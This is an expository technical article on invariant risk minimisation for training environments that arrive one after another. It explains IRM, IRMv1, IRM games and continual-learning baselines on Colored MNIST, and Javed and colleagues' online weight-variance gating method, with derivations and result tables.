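# Learning invariant features when training environments arrive one after another

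## Invariant features, spurious features and training in sequence

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with models that stay accurate when the source of their data changes. For example, several hospitals may want to train a shared model that predicts a diagnosis from patient records, which reach the model one hospital at a time. Another hospital, whose patients' records were not used in training, then starts to use the model. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) use a case like this to motivate their work in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*. The model may have learned signs of disease that hold for patients anywhere. It may equally have learned patterns specific to one hospital, such as those created by sending only the sickest patients to a particular scanner, which are useless or harmful at the next hospital.

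Most methods for telling invariant features from spurious ones assume joint training, in which data from every hospital are available from the start. The learner can then check directly which patterns hold in all of them. In sequential training, data arrive from one hospital after another, and the learner has little or no access to earlier records. In cumulative training, data also arrive in sequence, but the learner keeps all the earlier data and adds each new batch, though privacy rules or storage costs can make this impossible.

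### Environments, risk and two sorts of feature

An environment is a data source or period with its own distribution, in which the prediction problem is the same as in the others. Each hospital is an environment, and so is each decade of records at a single hospital. Write $X^e$ for an input from environment $e$ and $Y^e$ for its label. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss,

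$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimises the average loss on the available data and takes no account of which environment an example came from. Invariant learning aims at something harder, a low value of

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

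which is the risk in the worst of all the environments that might turn up (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). Nobody has data from most of those environments, so a method has to assume something about what they share with the ones in the training set.

The usual assumption is that some features are invariant and others are spurious. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. Grass is an excellent cue for "cow" in the pooled photographs, but comparing the two sets shows that the strength of this cue differs between countries, while the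 shape of a cow does not.

The same authors give a small regression in which one can follow the arithmetic:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both variables gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts nearly all its weight on $X_2$, which is the right choice as long as future data resemble the pooled data. If someone intervenes and sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM predictor makes very large errors, while the rule that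 uses only $X_1$ remains as accurate as before.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. Over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ it solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

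The objective is to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment and, among those candidates, to choose the one with the lowest total risk. Total risk is needed because the constraint alone is too easy to meet. In the regression above, a representation that discards the whole input satisfies the constraint but is useless for prediction.

The problem has two levels, since each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, and for a neural network that is close to unworkable. The practical form, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

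$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

In IRMv1, $\Phi$ is the entire predictor and $w$ is a multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if the multiplier changed slightly, and so whether the predictor's confidence is right for that environment. A predictor that relies on grass should be more confident in a country where 90% of cows stand on pasture than in one where 80% do, so no single scaling suits both countries and at least one gradient is nonzero. If the predictor relies on the animal's shape instead, one scaling can suit both. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly nonzero gradients are penalized, and at $\lambda = 0$ IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

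IRMv1 fails when environments arrive one after another because only a comparison between environments can distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. Within a single environment, a predictor can use any feature and still bring the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes to zero by adjusting its own scale.

### Stable features and causes

In the regression, the invariant feature was a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues generalize this link between invariance and causation. They consider all environments that interventions on the variables can produce, provided that the expected label given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in the label stays within a finite range. A predictor is invariant across all these environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. Intuitively, an intervention on another variable does not change the mechanism that produces the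 label, but can easily disturb a correlation that runs through an effect of the label or through a common cause.

Invariance alone does not show that a feature causes the label. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which the label generates both the invariant and the changeable features, but they note that the arrow between the label and the invariant features could equally point the other way, and the data would look the same. A symptom that a disease produces in the same way in every patient is an invariant feature, but it does not cause the disease. A feature may also be stable only across the environments at hand. If every training hospital uses the same make of scanner, quirks of its images will look as dependable as the disease itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the standard ways invariance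 objectives fail, because the environments did not vary the right nuisance. Invariance in training is evidence of a causal relation only if there are already grounds to think the environments differ in the relevant respects.

### Colored MNIST

Much of the experimental work on this subject uses one artificial data set or a variant of it. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into Colored MNIST in four steps:

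1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Draw a colour that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% of the time in the other, and 10% of the time in the test environment.
4. Paint the digit red or green accordingly.

Shape is the invariant feature here and colour the spurious one. The noise in the second step makes the task hard because it limits any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy, so colour is the better predictor in both training environments. ERM is correctly minimising its objective when it picks colour.

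| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that uses shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Rule that uses colour alone | 80 and 90 | 10 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained with IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Network trained with ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The upper three rows follow from the construction, and the lower three are measurements by Arjovsky and colleagues, averaged over ten runs. A test accuracy near 10% means that the network relies almost entirely on colour. Any accuracy well under 50% is evidence of reliance on colour, because a network that had learned nothing would do better. An accuracy around 50% is harder to interpret, since the network may be ignoring both cues or using shape on some images and colour on others. The ERM network's test accuracy of 17.1% is close to that of the pure colour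 rule. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% that colour alone gives on average, so it had probably memorised some of the noise too.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the data set to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the exact ERM predictor for unlimited data. On a scale from −1 to 1, it outputs 0.89 when both bits point to the positive class and −0.31 when shape points to the positive class and colour to the negative. The prediction follows colour whenever the two bits disagree, and in the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time. The predictor's squared-error loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

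Later experiments vary the details of the task. Alesiani and colleagues, for example, train models to classify digits as even or odd, and sometimes colour the background instead of the digit. The reference accuracies stay the same as long as the noise and colour rates do.

### Continual learning and what it protects

When data arrive in sequence, continual learning is the obvious field to draw on. It studies how to train a model on a sequence of data sets without losing what it learned before. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens when the updates that fit a network to new data overwrite weights that served the old data, so performance on the old data drops. Four families of remedies are common.

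Replay mixes stored examples from earlier environments into current training. One version, meta-experience replay (MER), adds a meta-learning update rule that smooths the transition between tasks.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered to the previous task. It estimates each weight's importance with the Fisher information, which roughly measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to that weight.

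Gradient episodic memory (GEM) keeps a small memory of earlier tasks, computes gradients on it, and corrects the direction of any update that would reduce accuracy on those tasks.

Variational continual learning (VCL) treats the weights $\theta$ as uncertain and updates a probability distribution over them by Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_t) \;\propto\; p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_{t-1})\; p(D_t \mid \theta),$$

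so that the distribution after one data set becomes the starting belief for the next. The exact distribution is out of reach for a neural network. VCL keeps a simpler approximation and penalises it for moving far from the previous one.

All four methods preserve past performance, but a network can do well on past data in Colored MNIST while still relying on colour. If it follows colour in the environment with 80% agreement and then in the one with 90%, it scores well on both. A method that preserves its earlier behaviour gives it no reason to stop using colour and may well reinforce the habit. This mismatch also appears in how learners are tested in continual learning and in domain generalisation, the field to which IRM belongs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tabulates common learning problems by their training and test data. In its table, continual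 learning tests on the training environments, while domain generalisation tests on a new one.

Replay is a partial exception, because it makes stored examples from an earlier environment available alongside current ones, and an invariance penalty could then compare them. Replay alone does not make that comparison, and Alesiani and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell in advance how much replay a problem needs. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the habit of shuffling data sets because it destroys information about how distributions differ between sources. Data that arrive in order have the advantage of keeping at least some of the boundaries between those sources.

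### Where IRM falls short with all the data at hand

A failure in a sequential experiment is not necessarily caused by training in sequence. IRM has known weaknesses even under joint training, and several of them have been proved.

IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues study the case in which the observed data are a linear function of some invariant features and $d_e$ changeable ones. With more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM with a linear representation recovers the predictor that uses only invariant features. With $d_e$ or fewer, some representation satisfies the IRM constraint, uses changeable features, and has lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective. This is possible because, with so few environments, the changeable features can be blended into a combination whose best coefficient is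 the same in every environment, and the constraint cannot detect that the combination is spurious. Two environments are presumably enough for Colored MNIST because it has, in effect, a single spurious feature, whereas hospital records may have thousands.

How much the environments differ matters as well as how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a separation $\gamma$ that measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may fail to identify the invariant features. In one structured setting, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the separation quadruples it, and a few contrasting environments can help more than many similar ones. The paper also shows that, under an assumption about the hardness of a related search problem, there are cases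 with only two environments where an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a reasonable number of samples but no fast algorithm can.

Non-linear models bring another difficulty. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one near the training environments and the ERM one everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data lie in the region where it matches the invariant predictor, so its IRM penalty is vanishingly small. On a test environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM predictor on almost every input, and if the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough, it is wrong nearly all the time. This existence proof does not establish that gradient descent would find such a predictor, but it rules out a general guarantee.

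IRMv1 also differs from the IRM objective it approximates. Kamath and colleagues show this on their two-bit problem with the rates changed, so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. With colour reversed at test, true IRM has a loss of 0.18 and ERM has a loss of 0.28. The predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows has a loss of 0.38, which is worse than using no penalty, and adding environments with similar colour rates does not fix this. The harm was smaller in real networks on the matching version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally. The strict form of the constraint is also fragile. With the original shape noise and three training environments, shifting the probabilities by half a percentage point or less, about what one expects from finite samples, turned its solution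 into the predictor that always outputs zero. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also found that IRMv1 does not reliably reach invariance and overfits when there are few environments. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, "over-invariance", where the penalty discards useful invariant features along with the spurious ones.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image data sets under equal conditions, and no algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. When they chose settings using only the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0% and ERM 67.0%. On Colored MNIST, the two scored about the same, at 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM did clearly better there, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when they used data from the test environment to choose settings. These Colored MNIST figures are averages over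 three environments, each used in turn as the test set, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% above. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original 66.9% also came from a search that used test data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports the same pattern in later benchmarks, including WILDS, a collection of data sets with naturally occurring shifts.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, using three different causal mechanisms, and reversed each shortcut at test. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set. In the film plots the label shapes the text, so the gain did not depend on a feature that causes the label,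 although class proportions were kept equal across environments. The conditions were favourable, because the language encoder was frozen, only a linear layer on top of it was trained, and the two training environments differed in precisely the shortcut that was reversed at test.

The gains shrink outside such conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference in which IRM helped when the researchers built environments around a known bias, but helped little when they used ordinary text genres as environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious cue is. Experiments on sequential training therefore need a joint-training baseline. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 can reach 66.9% with both environments present and well-chosen settings, so if it collapses under comparable tuning when the environments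 arrive one at a time, their sequential arrival is the likely cause. On natural images, IRM often fails to beat ERM even when all environments are available, so a poor sequential result is much weaker evidence that sequential arrival caused the failure.

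## Two colour environments in turn: what ERM and the gradient penalty learn

The simplest sequential experiment on Colored MNIST keeps the two original training environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, but presents them one after the other. IRMv1 then loses its whole advantage over ERM. Most of this failure could be predicted from the definition of IRM alone.

### IRM with a single environment

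With only one environment $e$, the IRM problem becomes

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi).$$

Take any representation $\Phi$ and fit the best classifier for it. The pair satisfies the constraint, because there is no second environment in which that classifier could turn out to be wrong. The constraint therefore excludes no representation at all, and the problem reduces to

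$$\min_{\Phi} \min_{w} R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

which is ERM on that environment. A representation that keeps only colour passes as easily as one that keeps only shape, and colour has the lower risk.

IRMv1 reduces to ERM in the same way, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If a network has reached the lowest possible risk in its one environment, rescaling its output cannot lower the risk further, so the penalty is zero. The ERM solution therefore minimises both terms of the objective.

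### What the penalty does to a colour rule

A predictor that uses only colour makes this concrete. Let it output the logit $s$ when the colour points to class 1 and $-s$ when it points to class 0. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a logit into a probability, so $\sigma(s)$ is the predictor's confidence in the colour. If colour is right with probability $a$, the logistic loss after multiplying the output by $w$ is

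$$R(w) = a \ln(1+e^{-ws}) + (1-a)\ln(1+e^{ws}),$$

and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$s\,\big(\sigma(s) - a\big).$$

IRMv1 penalises the square of this number. The penalty is zero when $s = 0$, where the predictor gives each label probability $1/2$, and when $\sigma(s) = a$, where its confidence equals the true reliability of the colour.

| Predictor | Logit $s$ | Gradient where colour is 90% reliable | Gradient where colour is 80% reliable |
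|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, fitted to the 90% environment | $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ | 0 | +0.220 |
| Colour, fitted to the 80% environment | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ | −0.139 | 0 |
| Colour, fitted to both | $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ | −0.087 | +0.087 |
| Shape, fitted to either or both | $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both environments are present, the best colour rule is slightly underconfident in one and slightly overconfident in the other. Zero is the only colour logit that makes the gradient zero in both. Shape is right 75% of the time in each environment, so a shape logit of $\ln 3$ makes the gradient zero in both.

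These gradients are small, so IRMv1 needs a large $\lambda$. The two squared gradients of the jointly fitted colour rule add up to about 0.015, while switching from colour to shape raises the total loss over the two environments from 0.845 to 1.125. The shape rule scores better than every colour-only rule only when $\lambda$ is about 20 or more.

When the environments arrive in turn, with the 90% one first, the colour logit settles at 2.20 and the penalty is zero. When the 80% environment replaces it, the gradient jumps to 0.220, so the penalty rises. But the learner can bring the penalty back to zero by lowering the logit to 1.39, and it still uses colour. In the opposite order, it raises the logit instead.

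The sequential learner can compute every term of IRMv1, since Arjovsky and colleagues estimate each environment's penalty from small batches of that environment's data alone. But sequential training no longer requires the same weights to satisfy all the terms at once. Alesiani and colleagues credit earlier work by Khurram Javed, Martha White and Yoshua Bengio with the observation that IRM needs data from all environments at the same time.

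The two-bit version of Colored MNIST makes it possible to draw the whole set of predictors that escape the penalty. Kamath and colleagues write the zero-gradient condition for squared loss as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)\big] = 0.$$

A predictor that treats the two classes symmetrically has two free numbers: its output $u$ when both bits point to the positive class, and its output $v$ when shape points to the positive class and colour to the negative. If colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, and shape does so with probability 0.25, the condition becomes

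$$(0.75 - 0.5\beta)\,u^2 + (0.25 + 0.5\beta)\,v^2 = (0.75-\beta)\,u + (\beta - 0.25)\,v.$$

For one value of $\beta$ this is an ellipse, and infinitely many predictors lie on it. With $\beta = 0.1$ these predictors include the colour rule $u = 0.8$, $v = -0.8$ and the shape rule $u = v = 0.5$. Subtracting the equation for $\beta = 0.2$ gives $u = v$ or $u + v = 2$, and the line $u + v = 2$ meets neither ellipse. Only the shape rule and the predictor that always outputs zero satisfy both conditions. A sequential learner moves from one ellipse to the other and never has to satisfy both conditions at once.

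Kamath and colleagues also prove that any two distinct environments in this family are enough to determine the full set of invariant predictors. Further environments rule out no more candidates, so a long sequence cannot make up for the lack of a comparison between two of its environments.

### IRM games

A second way to pursue the IRM objective comes from game theory. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each environment its own classifier $w^e$ and make predictions with the average,

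$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} w^e.$$

Training cycles through the environments, updating one environment's classifier at a time while the others stay fixed. Each update is a step that lowers the averaged classifier's loss on that environment's data. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no environment could lower its loss by changing only its own classifier. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that using a separate classifier for each environment removes IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers.

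Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages reached at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. Suppose there are two environments, and some other average $w'$ would give a lower loss in the first. Changing the first environment's classifier to $2w' - w^2$, where $w^2$ is the second environment's classifier, would produce that average. At equilibrium, changing an environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's loss, so the current average must already be optimal in both.

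With both environments available, the method does about as well as IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. Its accuracy on the reversed test environment was 59.9% when the classifiers worked directly on the images and 49.1% when they used a learned representation, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.4 points over ten runs. IRMv1 reached 62.8%, but its standard deviation was 9.6 points. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two versions of the method scored 69.3% and 70.2%, and IRMv1 scored 55.3%.

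Those results depend on when training stops. On the clothing images, the average classifier swung between about 88% training accuracy, when it was strongly correlated with colour, and about 75%, when the correlation was near zero. Ahuja and colleagues stopped in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold picked from the training curve. Stopping there is sensible if one already suspects a shortcut but would otherwise be a strange choice.

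When the environments arrive in sequence, the game has only one active player at a time. If the 80% environment comes first and its classifier then stays fixed at a colour logit of $\ln 4$, training on the 90% environment can bring the second classifier's logit to 3.01. The average is then $\ln 9$, which is again the best colour rule for the current environment. Ahuja and colleagues also ran ERM on each Colored MNIST environment separately, with test accuracies of 10.9% and 10.1%.

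### The sequential experiment

Alesiani and colleagues trained networks on the environments in sequence, using ERM, IRMv1, IRM games and the four continual learning methods introduced above (EWC, GEM, MER and VCL). The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. Each training environment contained 1,000 randomly drawn images, and GEM and MER could store 100 examples. The figures below are percentages averaged over five runs, with colour reversed at test.

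| Method | Training accuracy, 2 environments | Test accuracy, 2 environments | Test accuracy, 6 environments | Test accuracy, 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| IRMv1 | 85.3 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| IRM games | 86.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| EWC | 87.4 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| GEM | 87.4 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| MER | 87.3 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| VCL | 89.3 | 24.9 | 15.4 | 10.8 |

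A rule that used only colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% at test. IRMv1 came within half a point of both numbers, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across runs. The gradient penalty did not discourage the use of colour, as the calculation predicts. Under joint training in the same paper, IRMv1 reached 67.5%.

The 9.9% and 67.5% results are not directly comparable, because the joint runs used 50,000 images and the sequential runs used 2,000. The cleanest control would be joint training on the same 2,000 images. However, Alesiani and colleagues also trained IRMv1 on a single environment with 90% colour agreement, and test accuracy fell from 13.5% with 1,000 images to 10.5% with 5,000 and 9.7% with 50,000. More data from one environment only made the network rely more on colour, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the sequential failure.

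The single-environment runs also help explain the scores a little above 10%. With 1,000 images, training accuracy was 93.7%, more than colour alone can give, so the network had memorised some of the label noise. Memorisation makes its predictions on new images less regular, and in an environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, a random departure from the colour rule is usually an improvement. The 12% to 18% that most of the sequential baselines reached may therefore come from this noise rather than from anything they learned about shape. The scores for EWC, GEM and MER also varied widely, with standard deviations of about four to six points.

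VCL's 24.9% is the only baseline result that looks like progress. Alesiani and colleagues attribute it to the term that keeps each new distribution over the weights close to the previous one, but a network that classified 63% of images by colour and guessed on the rest would also score about 25%. VCL had the highest training accuracy of the seven methods, and it ran without dropout, which limits memorisation in the other networks by randomly switching off units. More environments should have helped if carrying the distribution forward were enough to isolate shape, but VCL's score fell to 15.4% with six environments and 10.8% with ten.

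Alesiani and colleagues searched around the settings recommended for each method and selected by performance in the test environment. The baselines therefore failed even with help from data that a real learner would not have, which makes poor tuning a weaker objection than usual. The paper's own methods, which add an invariance condition to the idea behind VCL, did better, with a best score of 46.0% on two environments.

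The gradient penalty can work on data from a single source if the data is first split into two groups to compare. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) splits one data set into artificial environments, which an invariance method then trains on. In the paper, IRMv1 trained this way on a single original environment reached 12.7% on 1,000 images, 42.9% on 10,000 and 67.2% on 50,000. The last figure is level with joint training, but it took far more images than the sequential baselines had. A random split would not help because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, two random halves of a data set have the same distribution. Separating images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not would help, because the reliability of colour then differs sharply between the groups.

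### Other images and coloured backgrounds

Alesiani and colleagues repeated the two-environment experiment on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters). They also compared coloured digits with digits on a coloured background. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | EMNIST | MNIST, coloured digits | MNIST, coloured background |
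|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.7 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| IRMv1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| IRM games | 10.8 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| EWC | 15.4 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GEM | 15.3 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| MER | 13.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| VCL | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

The failure also occurs when the background is coloured instead of the digit. This change made ERM, IRM games, EWC, GEM and MER worse by about five to seven points, which brought ERM and IRM games down to the level of the pure colour rule. IRMv1 was already performing too poorly to drop further. A plausible reason for the decline is that the background covers many more pixels than the strokes of a digit, so its colour is easier to pick up.

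Several entries in these tables are odd. EWC and GEM work differently, yet their means and standard deviations are identical everywhere except on Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST. Alesiani and colleagues reset the random seed for each method, so if neither remedy altered training much, the two columns may come from nearly identical runs. A variant of VCL that stores a small set of examples has the same results as plain VCL throughout. VCL also scores 24.9% on digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters, which is hard to explain if its predictions depend on shape at all.

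The paper reports two values for ERM, 12.7% and 14.9%, in what appears to be the same setting of two MNIST environments with coloured digits. The results for EWC, GEM, MER and IRM games also differ by about two to three points between the same two entries, while those for VCL and the paper's own methods do not. IRM games is below 10% in the text but mostly between 10.8% and 14.6% in the tables. These discrepancies make the ranking among the baselines unreliable, but they do not affect the main finding, because every baseline stays far below 50%.

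### Why preventing forgetting leaves colour in place

The same colour rule works in both environments, so only the confidence of the model's predictions has to change when training moves from one to the other. Catastrophic forgetting therefore does not explain the failure in this experiment.

Learning the invariant feature would even count as forgetting by the usual measure. If a network switched from colour to shape, its accuracy would drop from 90% to 75% in one training environment and from 80% to 75% in the other. Its average loss would rise from 0.325 to 0.562 in the first and from 0.500 to 0.562 in the second. GEM resists this change because the loss on its stored examples would rise. When the network relies on colour, EWC also resists the change because it protects the weights that carry colour.

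Storing every image would not solve the problem either, because minimising the ordinary loss on all of them is joint ERM, which scored 17.1% in the original Colored MNIST experiment and 10.5% in the replication by Ahuja and colleagues. MER uses replay to approximate that solution, and its score of 14.8% falls between those two. *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* argues that existing continual learning methods are prone to shortcuts because they optimise performance on the training environments. None of these baselines applied an invariance penalty to stored examples, because IRMv1 had no memory and GEM and MER had no penalty.

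## Online Colored MNIST: finding spurious features by how their weights change

A learner that no longer has its earlier data can still record how its weights have changed. When the two colour environments alternated, the weight on colour had to change at every switch, while a weight on shape could have stayed the same. *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) uses this difference to detect spurious features. Its learner receives one example at a time, stores none of them, and is not told when the environment changes.

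The changes they consider can be far apart in time. Seasons alter many correlations, for example, but a learner would have to store data for months to compare summer data with winter data directly, as IRM does. They call a feature spurious if the expected label given that feature drifts over time. This definition is close to IRM's but doesn't require a list of environments. They avoid calling the remaining features causes, because a feature that has been stable so far may still turn out to be spurious.

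### Weight variance and gates

The method starts from a linear classifier on binary features $f_1, \dots, f_n$. After every example, a gradient step on that example's loss changes the weights $w_i$. For each weight the method also keeps a running mean $u_i$ and a running variance $v_i$, which it updates only when feature $i$ is present:

$$u_i' = u_i + (1-\alpha)\,(w_i - u_i),$$

$$v_i' = v_i + (1-\beta)\,\big[(w_i - u_i)(w_i - u_i') - v_i\big].$$

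A prime marks the value after the update. With $\alpha = 0.999$ and $\beta = 0.9999$, the mean reflects roughly the last 1,000 appearances of the feature and the variance roughly the last 10,000.

Each feature also has a gate. The classifier multiplies $f_i$ by $\sigma(g_i)$, a number between 0 and 1, and every $g_i$ starts at zero, so all gates start half open. After a long warm-up, the method adjusts the gates at intervals:

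$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{1}{\|v\|_2^2}\Big(v_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\Big).$$

A gate closes if its weight has varied more than average and opens if its weight has varied less.

In a stream with the usual 25% label noise, the feature "green" might predict label 1 with 90% reliability in some periods and 80% in others. Colour and digit are independent given the label, so their contributions to the log-odds add up. The feature "the digit is 7" contributes $\ln 3$ in every period, while green contributes $\ln 9$ in the 90% periods and $\ln 4$ in the 80% periods. Half-open gates halve these contributions, so the weights have to be twice as large to compensate. The weight on 7 therefore settles near 2.20, while the weight on green moves between 4.39 and 2.77.

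If the green weight jumps straight to its new value, one switch adds about 0.13 to its running variance, and the weight on red mirrors it. Suppose the two colour features have $v_i = 0.13$ and the ten digit features have $v_i = 0$. A single update moves $g_i to about −3.2 for the colours and 0.6 for the digits, which leaves the colour gates 4% open and the digit gates 66% open. Real weights also fluctuate from one example to the next, so the difference between the gates is less clear. The learner could offset a closing gate by increasing the size of the weight behind it, but the method discourages this by penalising the absolute size of the weights.

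### The stream and the results

Javed and colleagues tested the method on Online Colored MNIST. In the main version, the learner gets ten indicators for the digit and two for the colour instead of images, so it doesn't have to recognise shapes. The digit stays the same from one step to the next with probability 65% and otherwise moves on by one to five. At each step, the hidden colour correlation has a 0.01% chance of switching between 0.8 and 0.9. After training, they froze the classifier and tested it for 100,000 steps with a correlation of 0.1.

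The comparison included plain online learning and two forms of IRM. Online IRM computes the gradient penalty from the latest example alone. Oracle IRM uses batches sorted by the hidden correlation, information that the other methods lack.

| Method | Accuracy on the training stream (%) | Accuracy with colour reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| Online IRM | 85.0 | 10.0 |
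| Oracle IRM | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Weight variance with gates | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The gated learner reached the 75% ceiling for rules that ignore colour. Online IRM, which had no second environment to compare, learned the pure colour rule. Lucky tuning does not explain the difference, since the gated learner failed in only 4 of the 36 settings that Javed and colleagues tried, and oracle IRM failed in 8 of 36. They tested plain online learning and online IRM over a wider range of settings, but in every run these methods either relied on colour or, under heavy regularisation, learned nothing and scored about 50%.

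The paper gives two versions of the training procedure. In the main text, training lasts one million steps and the gates start to move after 500,000, while in the appendix it lasts five million steps and the gates start to move after three million. The appendix version also subtracts a multiple of $v_i$ without comparing it to the average, so all gates close over time and the colour gates close fastest. In both versions, discarding two of the twelve ready-made features took at least a million examples.

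### What shuffling removes

Replay buffers often stabilise online learning, so Javed and colleagues tried adding one to online IRM, but the method still failed. Accuracy with colour reversed was 10.0% whether the buffer held the latest 100,000 examples or the latest 500,000.

The correlation switches about ten times in 100,000 steps, so even the smaller buffer normally held many examples of both correlations, and lack of variety cannot be the reason. But the buffer did not record which correlation each example came from. Random batches from it all contain roughly the same mixture, in which colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time, so IRM is in effect training on a single environment. Storing an environment label with each example would let IRM compare environments again.

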